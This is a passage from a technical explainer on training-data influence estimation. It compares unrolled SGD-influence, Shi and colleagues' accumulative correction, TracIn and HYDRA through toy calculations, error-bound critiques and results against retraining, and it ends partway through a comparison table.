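The proof tracks the error in the linear approximation. At each step, the Hessian at points between the two runs differs slightly from the Hessian on the actual run, which adds an error of at most ηL times the squared distance between the runs. Each later step can multiply this error by up to 1 + ηΛ. If the learning rate is exactly γ/√T and γΛ = 1, the combined factor can reach about 14,000 over 100 steps and about 10⁴³ over 10,000 steps. It could be even larger if the learning rate didn't shrink as runs got longer.

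A bound of that size isn't useful for a long run. One NeurIPS reviewer of Hara and colleagues' paper pointed out that it becomes loose as T increases. Another thought that the convex case was already well understood and that the non-convex theorem was more about "what can be proven" than "what we want to know". That seems fair, because although the theorem shows that large steps, a rapidly changing Hessian and many steps after the occurrence make the estimate worse, it can't be used to work out how wrong a particular score is.

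The bound describes the worst case, in which every step stretches the error as much as possible, but actual runs can also diverge exponentially. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) prove a related bound on the distance between two runs, which is exponential in the sum of the learning rates. They also measured that distance for BERT, a language model, and ResNet, an image classifier. Starting from a partly trained model, they gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training with the same mini-batches as the original run. The distance between the runs grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly, at a rate that depended on the extra weight. This is a bad sign for any first-order estimate, which assumes that doubling the extra weight doubles the shift at every step.

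Schioppa and colleagues also found that in BERT, influence scores predicted the effect of reweighting well for the first few steps, but the correlation then fell to around zero. They conclude that influence methods can only predict the effects of a limited amount of training. They computed their scores from the starting checkpoint alone, so this result is only weak evidence about the product formula, which accounts for the later steps.

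Deng and colleagues tested unrolled estimates more directly, by comparing them with the effect of removing a single occurrence of an example in small networks trained on handwritten digits. The error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the occurrence. For occurrences very close to the end of training, the estimates ranked the examples within a mini-batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested. Late occurrences of an example are therefore much easier to score accurately than early ones.

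### Tests against retraining

Hara and colleagues tested the method on datasets small enough that they could retrain the model without each example in turn. They used Adult (census records), posts from two computer hardware forums in 20Newsgroups, and the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST. From each dataset they made 100 random draws of 200 training and 200 validation examples, and the query was the average validation loss.

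The experiments used logistic regression, which has a convex loss, and a small neural network with two layers of eight units each, which has a non-convex loss. The baseline was the classical influence function in the form given by Koh and Liang. The Jaccard index was computed on lists of 20 examples, the 10 most influential in each direction.

| Dataset and model | Kendall, SGD-influence | Kendall, influence function | Jaccard, SGD-influence | Jaccard, influence function |
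|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20Newsgroups, logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Adult, network | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| 20Newsgroups, network | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, network | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence did better in every row. For logistic regression it came close to the true ordering, but for the networks it was much less accurate. A Jaccard index of 0.25 means that about 8 of the 20 examples on the predicted list belonged there, compared with about 2 for a random list.

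The number of steps doesn't explain the difference, since the networks trained for only 100 steps and the logistic regressions for 200 to 800. However, the logistic regressions used a learning rate that fell over time, which also makes the estimate more accurate, so convexity doesn't account for the whole gap.

The comparison with the influence function is harder to interpret for the networks. Their Hessians have negative eigenvalues, so Hara and colleagues added 1.0 to every diagonal entry, as Koh and Liang suggest. This changes the multiplier from 1/λ to 1/(λ + 1). In directions with little curvature, the multiplier is then about 1 instead of a large number, so the inverse Hessian barely changes the gradient there. A different constant might have given a better baseline, and one reviewer asked whether a poor choice of constant explained the large gap on MNIST.

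When Shi and colleagues repeated the tests with 400 training examples and 20 random seeds, SGD-influence again had Kendall correlations above 0.9 for logistic regression. For the neural networks, the correlations were only 0.41 on Adult, 0.22 on 20Newsgroups and 0.40 on MNIST. The method's accuracy on neural networks evidently depends a lot on the set-up, and even the best of these results is for a model with very few parameters.

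### Cleansing and the last-epoch shortcut

In the other experiment, Hara and colleagues tested whether removing the examples with the most harmful scores improves a model. They trained convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, for 20 epochs on 50,000 MNIST images or 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. They scored each training image by its effect on the loss over 10,000 held-out images, removed the most harmful ones and retrained. They did this for 30 random splits of the data.

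Removing 100 images picked by SGD-influence lowered the test error rate in 25 of the 30 MNIST runs and 26 of the 30 CIFAR-10 runs. The average improvement was statistically significant for removals of 10 to 1,000 images from MNIST and 10 to 100 from CIFAR-10. The influence function produced smaller but still significant improvements. Removing random images, or those that two outlier detectors rated most unusual, did not improve the error rate significantly. Outlier detection tended to pick images with noisy or vivid backgrounds, while SGD-influence picked ones with confusing shapes.

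In the same experiment, Hara and colleagues also tried running the backward pass through only the last epoch. This needs a twentieth of the storage and compute. If the 30,000-step run above had 20 epochs, storage would fall from 12 TB to 0.6 TB. The shortcut worked about as well as the full method, and they concluded that retracing one epoch is enough in practice.

Their main results are weak evidence for this conclusion, because the retrained model saw all the images for 19 epochs and the harmful ones were missing only from the last. The last-epoch score is the right estimate for that kind of removal, whereas the full score also counts effects from earlier epochs, which the retraining left in place. In an appendix they removed the images from all 20 epochs, and the two versions again performed about equally well. That is better evidence, although cleansing only requires a method to find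 a few hundred harmful images, not to estimate how harmful each one is.

Suzuki, Kobayashi and Narihira (2021), in *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions*, took the shortcut further by storing only the final parameters. They use these in place of θ_t at every step of the last epoch, reasoning that the parameters change little by then. For their MNIST network, storing all 20 epochs would take 38.64 GB, nearly a thousand times as much as the training images at one byte per pixel. Storing the last epoch takes 1.932 GB, and storing the final parameters takes 1.236 MB. Over 10 repetitions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, cleansing with their scores improved accuracy about as much as cleansing with last-epoch scores. They did not check individual scores against retraining.

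A truncated score can be far too small and still rank examples well. In the earlier illustration with four epochs of fifty steps, a direction with curvature 0.01 retained most of the push from every occurrence, so if the pushes are equal, the last occurrence accounts for only about 27% of the total. But if this holds for all examples, every score shrinks by a similar factor and the order stays the same.

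The order can change when examples' gradients develop differently during training. For example, the network may have memorised a mislabelled image by the last epoch. The image's gradient is then close to zero, and so is its last-epoch score, even if it moved the parameters a long way in earlier epochs and much of that change remains. The full sum would include those earlier effects, though it estimates them less reliably than late ones. Truncation is therefore reasonable for finding examples that are still harmful at the end of training, but poor for measuring an example's contribution over the whole run.

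## Accumulative SGD-influence and removal at every occurrence

The sum over occurrences incorrectly estimates the effect of full removal even when every loss is quadratic, because the update matrices at an example's later occurrences still include the example's own curvature. The accumulative SGD-influence estimator of Shi and colleagues removes that curvature at each of these steps.

### The corrected recursion

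Let θ′_t be the parameters in the run without example z, and let Δ_t = θ′_t − θ_t. Both runs start from the same parameters, so Δ_0 = 0. Suppose that z is in mini-batch t. The actual run uses all B gradients, while the other run uses B − 1 of them and still divides by B. Subtracting one update from the other gives

Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t − (η_t / B) Σ [∇ℓ(z_i, θ′_t) − ∇ℓ(z_i, θ_t)] + (η_t / B) g_t, where the sum is over the examples z_i in mini-batch t other than z.

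So far this is exact. The approximation is to replace each bracket with the Hessian of z_i at θ_t times Δ_t. If the sum included z, the Hessians would add up to B H_t. It doesn't, so z's own Hessian H_{z,t} has to come off that total:

Δ_{t+1} ≈ (J_t + (η_t / B) H_{z,t}) Δ_t + (η_t / B) g_t.

At steps without z, the recursion is Δ_{t+1} ≈ J_t Δ_t, as before.

The same formula is easier to interpret with the terms grouped differently:

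Δ_{t+1} ≈ J_t Δ_t + (η_t / B) (g_t + H_{z,t} Δ_t).

The last bracket estimates z's gradient at θ′_t, the parameters of the run without z. The older sum removes the update z contributed in the actual run, while the corrected recursion removes the update z would have contributed at θ′_t. These updates are equal at z's first occurrence, where Δ_t is still zero, so the correction changes nothing in one-epoch training.

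For quadratic losses the Hessian doesn't depend on θ. The approximation is then exact, and the recursion reproduces full removal at every step.

### The two-example calculation with the correction

Take the run in which A has target 2, B has target 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the order is A, B, A, B. If A's weight is 1 + ε, the parameter goes from 0 to 1 + ε, then to 0.5(1 + ε), and it ends at

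θ_4 = 0.75(1 + ε) − 0.125(1 + ε)² = 0.625 + 0.5ε − 0.125ε².

The slope at ε = 0 is 0.5, so the derivative predicts that removing A changes θ_4 by −0.5. Setting ε = −1 gives θ_4 = 0, a change of −0.625.

In the corrected recursion, A's curvature of 1 adds 0.5 to the update matrix at A's steps, bringing it to 1. This is correct because, with one example per mini-batch, the run without A leaves the parameters unchanged at those steps.

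| Step | Example | Older factor | Older estimate after the step | Corrected factor | Corrected estimate after the step | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | A | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 3 | B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.625 | −0.625 |

The older estimate is wrong at step 2 because it uses A's gradient from the actual run, which was −1.5. In the run without A, the parameter is 0 and A's gradient would be −2. The correction H_{z,t} Δ_t = −0.5 accounts for the difference.

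To see where the ε² term comes from, give A's two occurrences separate weights, 1 + ε_1 and 1 + ε_2. The final parameter is then

θ_4 = 0.625 + 0.125ε_1 + 0.375ε_2 − 0.125ε_1ε_2.

The only nonlinear term in θ_4 is the product of ε_1 and ε_2, which vanishes if either occurrence keeps its normal weight. Leaving out only the first occurrence changes θ_4 by −0.125, and leaving out only the second changes it by −0.375. Leaving out both lowers θ_4 by 0.125 more than the sum of these two changes, and the derivative misses exactly this extra amount.

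For any two occurrences at steps s < t, multiplying out the corrected matrices produces the extra term

(η_t / B) J_{T−1} ··· J_{t+1} H_{z,t} J_{t−1} ··· J_{s+1} (η_s / B) g_s.

This follows the first missing push to the second occurrence, converts it into a change in z's gradient there, and carries that change to the end of training. In the calculation above, it equals 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.125. With K occurrences there are K(K − 1)/2 such pairs, as well as triples and larger groups, and the recursion sums their contributions without listing them.

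When the loss isn't quadratic, ε² terms also arise because the Hessians of all the examples change as the parameters move. The corrected recursion ignores this change, so the method of Shi and colleagues is only a partial second-order correction for a neural network. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) approximates refitting by a Taylor series in the data weights that can include such ε² terms, though for a model at its optimum.

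### Whether the older sum treats epochs separately

Shi and colleagues describe the older method as a sum of "disjoint one-epoch approximations" that ignores how exclusions compound. Hara and colleagues did construct it as a sum of one-epoch approximations, but the same sum also solves a single recursion that runs through all the epochs without restarting. In the calculation above, the method halves A's first push at A's second step, so it carries the effect of the first epoch into the second.

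Tracking the difference between the runs continuously isn't enough to fix the error either. *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracks it from each epoch into the next to delete examples from a finished model, but still arrives at the older sum because it leaves the deleted example's curvature in the update matrix.

"Disjoint" is a fair description in a narrower sense. Each term of the older sum estimates the effect of removing one occurrence while keeping all the others, and the correction would make that estimate wrong. Skipping only A's first step changes θ_4 by −0.125, which is what the older sum assigns to that step. The corrected recursion assigns it −0.25 because it assumes that A is missing at the later step too. Deng and colleagues test their estimates against the removal of a single occurrence, so their results are not evidence for or against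 the correction.

Taking the deleted example's gradient at the new parameters also predates 2025. *DeltaGrad* (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) updates a model after deletions by following the run without the deleted examples step by step. It computes the deleted examples' gradients exactly at the new parameters, so those examples' curvature never causes an error. For the rest of the data, it starts from stored gradients and estimates the change from past steps, with an exact recalculation every few steps. This was up to 6.5 times faster than retraining in the paper's tests. But it handles one set of deletions at a time, so scoring every example would take a separate run for each.

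### What the two recursions converge to

Changing the first target from 4 to 1 in the previous section's batch of four examples gives the losses ½(θ − a_i)², with targets a_i of 1, 0, 0 and 0. A long training run converges to θ = 0.25, or to 0 without the first example, so the true effect of removal is −0.25.

At convergence the first example's gradient is −0.75, so its removal adds −0.75η/4 to the difference Δ between the runs at each step. In the older recursion, each step also subtracts ηΔ. The difference stops changing when these two amounts are equal, so ηΔ = −0.75η/4 and Δ = −0.1875. In the corrected recursion, only the other three examples shrink the difference, so 0.75ηΔ = −0.75η/4 and Δ = −0.25.

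More generally, when full-batch training converges to a minimum with positive curvature, the older recursion converges to the classical influence function, and the corrected one converges to the result of a single Newton step on the remaining data. That step jumps to the minimum of the parabola that matches the remaining data's loss at the current parameters. Statisticians have compared these two quantities for decades. In linear regression, the Newton step is exact. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the known result that the influence function is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, roughly its share of the total curvature along its own direction. In the batch of four, h = ¼, so correcting the influence function's estimate gives 0.1875/(1 − ¼) = 0.25.

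The correction matters more when an example's leverage is higher. If the batch had 400 examples instead of four, with one target at 1 and the rest at 0, the older estimate would be off by only a quarter of a percent. In linear regression with d parameters and n examples, the average leverage is at most d/n, so large errors require many parameters per example or an example with unusual features.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found this pattern in logistic regression on image, text and audio data. They removed 0.1% to 5% of the training examples and refitted the model. The influence function typically underestimated the effect, while adding up one Newton step per example came close to it. The gap narrowed with more examples per parameter or stronger regularisation (a penalty on large parameters). This may explain why the older sum works well for Qiao and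 colleagues in a strongly regularised logistic regression on MNIST. Even after they deleted 30% of the data, the predicted and actual changes in the loss on the deleted examples had a Spearman correlation of 0.95.

Rankings can be less accurate than one would expect from the average error, because the factor 1/(1 − h) differs between examples. Hu and colleagues construct linear regressions in which the wrong example gets the highest influence-function score because the most influential example has higher leverage.

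Scores corrected separately for each example also don't add up to the effect of removing a group. Hu and colleagues prove that if a dataset contains c copies of an example, each with leverage h, removing all of them has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. For two copies with a leverage of ¼ each, that is three times the effect instead of twice. As with repeated occurrences, each missing copy makes the others matter more. A recursion for the whole group would have to remove every member's curvature. Adding up individually corrected scores, as a test like the LDS does, would still underestimate the effect of deleting a cluster of near-duplicates.

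Both recursions multiply the parameter change by the query's gradient, which assumes that the query is linear. This adds an error that no correction to the parameters can remove. If the query is the loss on the first of the four examples, removing that example raises the loss from 0.281 to 0.5, an increase of 0.219. The older recursion gives an increase of 0.141, and the corrected one gives 0.188 even though its parameter change is exactly right. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) analyses what happens as the leverage approaches 1. Both estimates of an example's effect on its own loss then capture a fraction of the true change that shrinks to zero, though it shrinks more slowly for the Newton estimate.

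### Problems with the error bounds

Shi and colleagues state bounds according to which both methods become more accurate as training goes on, the corrected one much faster. Suppose that losses are strongly convex, with curvature between λ and Λ, that no gradient is longer than G, and that z first occurs at step s. The claimed bounds on the error after T steps are

older sum: 2G / (λB(T − s)),

corrected recursion: (ηG / B)(1 − ½ηλ)^{T−s−1}.

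As noted in the previous section, the batch of four contradicts the bound for the older sum. Starting from θ = 0 with η = ½, the error after T steps is 0.0625 × (1 − 0.5^T − T × 0.5^T), which rises towards 0.0625 as T grows.

| Steps | True effect | Older estimate | Size of the error | Claimed bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.188 | −0.172 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| 5 | −0.242 | −0.191 | 0.051 | 0.1 |
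| 10 | −0.250 | −0.188 | 0.062 | 0.05 |
| 100 | −0.250 | −0.188 | 0.0625 | 0.005 |

The example meets the theorem's conditions, with one qualification. All the curvatures are 1, so λ = Λ = 1. The theorem requires a batch size B of at least 4Λ/λ = 4, which is exactly the batch size here. The learning rate must be at most 1/Λ and at most Bλ/(4Λ²), both of which equal 1. A third limit on the learning rate depends on how fast the Hessian changes, and it has no effect here because the Hessian is constant.

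The theorem requires gradients to have norm at most G at every θ. No strongly convex loss on an unbounded space satisfies this, because its gradient keeps growing with distance from the minimum, so the theorem read literally would never apply. The sensible reading is that the bound holds at every θ the runs reach, much as Wu and colleagues assume it only along the sequence of parameters that training visits. Both runs here stay between 0 and 0.25, where every gradient has norm at most 1.

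The bound for the corrected recursion also fails, though the counterexample requires a non-quadratic loss. Suppose a batch contains one example with loss ½(θ − 0.87)² and seven with loss ½θ² + θ³/3. Training from 0 converges to 0.1, and the curvature between these points ranges from 1 to 1.2. (Outside that interval the seven losses can continue as parabolas, which keeps them strongly convex.) Removing the first example changes the result by −0.1. The older estimate of this change converges to −0.082 and the corrected one to −0.092. The correction closes a little over half of the gap, but the rest remains however long training lasts, while the claimed bound shrinks to zero.

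The proofs mishandle the remainder of the Taylor approximation. That remainder depends on Δ_t, the distance between the two runs, because the approximation extends from one run to the other. Shi and colleagues instead bound it in terms of the estimation error, which they define in one lemma as θ′_t − θ_t, the distance itself. The runs stay apart as long as the example has any effect, so each step adds new error. The error would die out only if the remainder shrank along with it. Their derivation for the older sum also uses, at every step, an update that is valid only when z is absent, so it never properly accounts for the effect of z's own curvature.

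DeltaGrad has a more believable guarantee. For strongly convex losses, Wu and colleagues prove that its error is of smaller order than the fraction of the data removed. The effect of removing the data is roughly of the same order as that fraction, so the error shrinks relative to the effect as the fraction gets smaller. The guarantee does not require the error to vanish with more training.

For non-convex losses, Shi and colleagues bound the error of each method, and both bounds contain the factor exp(γΛ√T), where the learning rate is again γ/√T. Dividing one bound by the other cancels this factor. They conclude that the corrected method's error is at most a fraction of the older method's, and that this fraction shrinks to zero as training lengthens. This doesn't follow, because an error of at most 1 can still be larger than an error of at most 100. The claim is also false for one-epoch training,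 where the two methods give identical estimates, so the ratio of their errors is 1 however many steps the epoch has. The proof of the corrected method's bound also relies throughout on an unproven assumption that the error stays below a small constant.

The recursion's derivation is still sound, but these limitations mean that the case for using it on neural networks has to rest on experiments.

### Tests against retraining

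Shi and colleagues repeated Hara and colleagues' tests with 400 training examples and 20 seeds, and also scored the corrected estimates. The overlap in the table is the Jaccard index for the most influential 10% of examples.

| Clean data | Kendall, older | Kendall, corrected | Overlap, older | Overlap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 20Newsgroups, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
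| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Adult, network | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 20Newsgroups, network | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| MNIST, network | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

For logistic regression on 20Newsgroups, the correction matters a lot. An overlap of 0.69 means about 33 of the 40 examples on the predicted list belonged there, and 0.94 means about 39. This fits the leverage argument. The inputs record which words a post contains, so a post with rare words supplies much of the curvature in the directions for those words.

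The gains are small for the networks. On 20Newsgroups, the corrected list has about 11 of the 40 right instead of 10. The Kendall correlations vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.16, several times the largest gain. Because both methods score the same runs, a small advantage could still be real if it is consistent, but means and standard deviations alone can't show whether it is. The estimates for these networks are poor mostly for reasons other than the removed example's curvature.

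Shi and colleagues also report a 38% relative gain in Kendall correlation for networks, averaged over five settings with noise added to the inputs. Most of that average comes from the noisy 20Newsgroups data, where the correlation rose by 114%, from 0.05 to 0.11, though both values are close to useless. The average absolute gain was 0.04. When they flipped 10% or 30% of the training labels instead, the average relative gain was under 7%.

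The correction also reduced the root mean squared error on clean data, by an average of 17% for the networks (8% on Adult, 2% on 20Newsgroups and 41% on MNIST). In logistic regression with noisy inputs, however, it slightly lowered the Kendall correlation in two of the five settings.

The corrected method improved most on the older one in long runs. Shi and colleagues trained on 20Newsgroups for 40 epochs with ten seeds and several combinations of batch size and learning rate. In the most favourable logistic regression setting, the corrected method's error was 1% lower than the older method's at epoch 2 and 86% lower by epoch 38. The older method's overlap fell to 0.4, while the corrected method's stayed above 0.6. In the corresponding network setting, the older method's overlap fell from 0.82 to below 0.7, while the corrected method's stayed above 0.8.

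These results are the best evidence for the correction in neural networks, because its advantage grows with the number of repetitions, as the interaction between occurrences implies it should. Across the network settings, the correction cut the error at epoch 38 by 32% to 46%, which is useful but far from a ratio that shrinks to zero. The training set-up evidently matters even more, since the overlap for a network on the same dataset was only 0.14 to 0.16 in the main comparison.

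In one logistic regression setting, with a learning rate of 0.01, the error unexpectedly rose over the 40 epochs. Shi and colleagues attribute this to steps too small to correct the accumulated bias. A simpler explanation is that the run was still far from convergence, so the effect of removal was still growing and the error grew with it. The error also rises in the early steps of the run with a batch size of four.

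They also repeated the cleansing experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with five seeds. On MNIST, removing the ten images that the corrected scores ranked as most harmful lowered the test error from about 0.875% to 0.72%. On CIFAR-10, the lowest error was 15.5% with the corrected scores and about 15.8% with the older ones. Shi and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 result as a 30% improvement in error reduction, but the relative drop in the error rate is only about 2%. The difference of 0.3 percentage points amounts to 30 images in a test set of 10,000, which is weak evidence of a practical benefit with five seeds.

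### Compute and proposed savings

SGD-influence scores all examples in one backward pass because it uses the same update matrices for every example. With the correction, the matrix at step t depends on which example is removed, so each example needs its own forward pass. Shi and colleagues calculate that the corrected method needs roughly n times as much computation for n training examples.

The cleansing experiment on MNIST had 50,000 training images and about 15,600 steps. The full calculation would take nearly 800 million Hessian-vector products and would have to store 50,000 vectors, each the length of the parameter vector.

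The obvious alternative is to retrain without each example, which takes n runs with one mini-batch gradient per step. A Hessian-vector product usually takes at least twice as long as a gradient, so by this count the corrected estimates for all examples take longer to compute than the exact answers. The same is true for a shortlist, since someone who wants accurate effects for 100 suspicious examples can rerun training 100 times with the same seed and data order. The corrected recursion saves time only if it shares work between examples or uses approximations that retraining can't.

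Shi and colleagues suggest several such shortcuts. One is to compute the products for many examples together in one fused operation, which reduces the running time but not the number of products. Another is to restrict the calculation to the most important layers, such as the last one, which shrinks both the vectors and the products. This is probably the most useful shortcut, but it leaves out any effect that passes through the other layers. A third is to store only some checkpoints and interpolate between them, which saves storage but leaves the number of products unchanged.

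Another suggestion is to apply the correction with probability one half and use the older update otherwise. Making this choice anew at each occurrence saves little computation, because every example still has its own vector to propagate through every step. A further suggestion is to use the correction only in influential stages, such as the warm-up and the first few epochs. That would reduce the number of products, but the correction is zero at an example's first occurrence and had its largest measured benefit after dozens of epochs, so stopping early would lose much of that benefit.

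## TracIn and HYDRA, which leave out curvature

The correction by Shi and colleagues makes unrolling more accurate but too slow to run on every example. TracIn and HYDRA instead drop the update matrices, so they need gradients but no Hessian-vector products. TracIn comes from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), and HYDRA comes from the paper of the same name (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021).

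### The formulas next to the full sum

For plain SGD without weight decay, the full sum predicts that removing example z changes the query f by

Σ_t (η_t / B) δ_t ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ J_{T−1} ··· J_{t+1} g_t.

HYDRA sets every Hessian to zero, which turns each update matrix into the identity:

Σ_t (η_t / B) δ_t ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ g_t.

TracIn has no update matrices either, and it takes the query's gradient at step t instead of at the end:

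Σ_t (η_t / B) δ_t ∇f(θ_t)ᵀ g_t.

HYDRA approximates the full sum. It assumes that each parameter change caused by a training example carries through to the end of training unaltered, then calculates how much the total change matters to the finished model.

TracIn starts instead from the case where each step uses one example and the query is the loss on a test input. Pruthi and colleagues define z's ideal influence as the total fall in that loss over the steps that use z. The ideal influences of all training examples add up to the total fall in the loss over training. When a step uses a mini-batch, there is no obvious way to divide the fall among its examples, so Pruthi and colleagues approximate it by a dot product of gradients, which splits into one term per example.

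TracIn therefore estimates how much the model improved on the query while training on z, not how the model would perform on it without z. Pruthi and colleagues see this as an advantage when the data contain near-copies. Deleting one copy may have almost no effect even if the copies together matter a lot, whereas TracIn gives each copy a share of the improvement. However, an example keeps its share even if later training completely undoes its effect.

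In practice, TracIn uses only a few saved checkpoints:

Σ_i η_i ∇f(θ_{t_i})ᵀ ∇ℓ(z, θ_{t_i}), with the sum over the checkpoints i.

This version assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints, and it ignores when in that interval the visit happened. It can also score an example that was never in the training data, and such a score can't measure the effect of removing that example.

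HYDRA carries the vector r_t forward through every training step for each example. For 50,000 examples and the smaller network used by Chen, Li and colleagues, which has 61,706 parameters, these vectors take about 12 GB in 32-bit precision. The checkpoint version of TracIn needs far less storage, and a user can compute the training gradients once, compress them and search them again for each new query.

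### The two-example run without curvature

In the run A, B, A, B with A's target at 2, A pushes θ up by 1 at its first occurrence and by 0.75 at its second. If the query is the final value of θ, HYDRA adds these pushes and predicts that removing A changes it by −1.75. The true change is −0.625, and the full sum, which includes curvature, gives −0.5. HYDRA counts the first push at eight times the size that remains at the end of the run, and the second at twice.

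TracIn also gives −1.75 here, because this query has the same gradient everywhere. The methods give different results if the query is A's own loss, ½(θ − 2)², which falls from 2 to 0.945 during the run.

| Quantity | First occurrence | Second occurrence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sum | 0.172 | 0.516 | 0.688 |
| HYDRA | 1.375 | 1.031 | 2.406 |
| TracIn | 2.000 | 1.125 | 3.125 |
| Actual fall in the loss at A's steps | 1.500 | 0.844 | 2.344 |
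| Actual rise in the loss if A is removed | | | 1.055 |

HYDRA's prediction for removal is more than twice the true value. TracIn estimates how much the loss fell at A's own steps, which was 2.344, and overestimates it by a third because the learning rate is so large. HYDRA's prediction is closer to 2.344, but only by coincidence. B's two steps raised the loss by 1.289, so the overall drop was 1.055.

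### Why the error grows with the number of epochs

If the same run continues for ten epochs, HYDRA predicts that removing A changes θ by −7.11, while the true change is −0.67. After the first few epochs, A's step raises θ by about two thirds in each epoch and B's step brings it back down. HYDRA adds up A's increases without subtracting what B's steps undo. The full sum reduces each increase to account for the steps that follow it, so it levels off at about −0.44.

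Curvature varies enormously between directions, so HYDRA overstates some examples far more than others, which can distort its rankings. If curvature were the same in every direction, HYDRA would overstate all examples in much the same way and could still rank them well. The earlier illustration had fifty steps per epoch and a learning rate of 0.1. If an example gives equal pushes at the end of each of 20 epochs in that setting, the effect left at the end of training equals about 13 pushes in a direction with curvature 0.01, but only about one in a direction with curvature 1. HYDRA counts 20 in both cases, so it favours examples that push in high-curvature directions. In directions with negative curvature, it instead understates the effect of early occurrences.

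### What HYDRA keeps, and its error bound

HYDRA drops the Hessian of the loss on the data but keeps the effects of weight decay and momentum. Weight decay adds αθ to the gradient, for a small constant α, which pulls the parameters towards zero. The Hessian of the weight decay term is αI, so including it takes negligible computation. With weight decay, HYDRA's update matrix is (1 − η_t α)I, which shrinks the effects of earlier training steps slightly and equally in all directions.

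Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous update direction to the current gradient. Let m_t be the derivative of this running total with respect to z's weight. Using the weight 1 + ε as before, the recursion is

m_{t+1} = β m_t + α r_t + (δ_t / B) g_t,

r_{t+1} = r_t − η_t m_{t+1}.

With momentum β = 0.9, a gradient keeps contributing to parameter updates after its own step, and its total contribution approaches ten times its contribution at that step. The algorithm box in *HYDRA* has its two branches swapped, so it adds z's gradient at the steps where z is absent. The supplement gives the correct equations for an implementation.

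Chen, Li and colleagues prove a bound on the error in r_t for full-batch gradient descent without momentum. They assume that:

- the loss is twice differentiable and training converges;
- the curvature of the data loss is at most L in size;
- the learning rate never rises, and η_t α stays between 0 and 1;
- the true derivative r_t has norm below some constant M.

The error is then less than L M η_0 / (η_t α).

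The bound doesn't grow with the number of steps if the learning rate is constant, but it is very loose. Predicting zero for every example would have an error below M, so the bound is better than that only if L is smaller than α, meaning the loss curves less than the weight decay term. In the MNIST experiments α was 0.00002, so with L = 1 and a constant learning rate, the bound would be 50,000 times M.

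A second theorem states that the error shrinks to zero if the learning rate decays exponentially. The proof requires (1 − η_t α)^t to go to zero, but under such a schedule it goes to 1. The theorem is also false, because an exponentially decaying learning rate has a finite sum, so training soon nearly stops and the error built up by then remains.

### The original experiments

Chen, Li and colleagues tracked 500 Fashion-MNIST images through 200 epochs, once with the Hessian and once without. The average error in r_t from leaving out the Hessian levelled off at 0.74 after about 70 epochs, probably because the schedule halved the learning rate whenever progress stalled, so late steps hardly changed anything. Weight decay can't explain the levelling off, since at the initial learning rate it would need hundreds of epochs to shrink old errors much.

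After epoch 100, HYDRA's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.986 with the scores that used the Hessian, and the wrong sign for 1.4% of examples. The influence function's scores had a correlation of 0.82 and the wrong sign for 13%. Both methods were compared with the unrolled derivative, not with retraining. HYDRA's results show that the Hessian barely affected the ranking in this one setting, where the learning rate had fallen.

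Dropping the Hessian also cut the time to track 20,000 examples for one epoch from about 49 hours to 3 minutes, a 971-fold speedup over a forward pass that keeps the Hessian. The speedup over the backward pass of Hara and colleagues would be much smaller when there are few queries.

In a data-cleaning test, Chen, Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to 80% of the training images, discarded the 80% with the lowest scores and retrained. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72% after cleaning with HYDRA, 42% with the influence function and 31% with no cleaning. With half the labels wrong, cleaning with HYDRA still improved accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not on Fashion-MNIST.

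Pruthi and colleagues also tested whether TracIn can find wrong labels. They changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels and ranked the images by self-influence, the score of an example for its own loss. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for the influence function and for representer points, a method based on the last layer. This is good evidence that TracIn finds label errors, but little evidence of how well it links one example to another. The dot product of an example's gradient with itself is the gradient's squared length, so the test mostly shows that mislabelled images have large gradients during training.

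Pruthi and colleagues also tested TracIn's approximations. On MNIST, the dot products correlated at 0.978 with the actual change in loss at each step, so the linear approximation is fine at ordinary learning rates. The choice of checkpoints matters more. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than the final checkpoint did, because gradients are tiny once the loss has flattened. They recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily.

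### How much curvature matters when the test is retraining

Bae and colleagues compared both methods with retraining, using a small network trained on about 10% of Fashion-MNIST for 20 epochs at a constant learning rate. Each retraining run used a random half of that data. The table also includes their own method, SOURCE, which approximates the product of update matrices.

| Method | LDS, scores from one run | LDS, scores averaged over ten runs |
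|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
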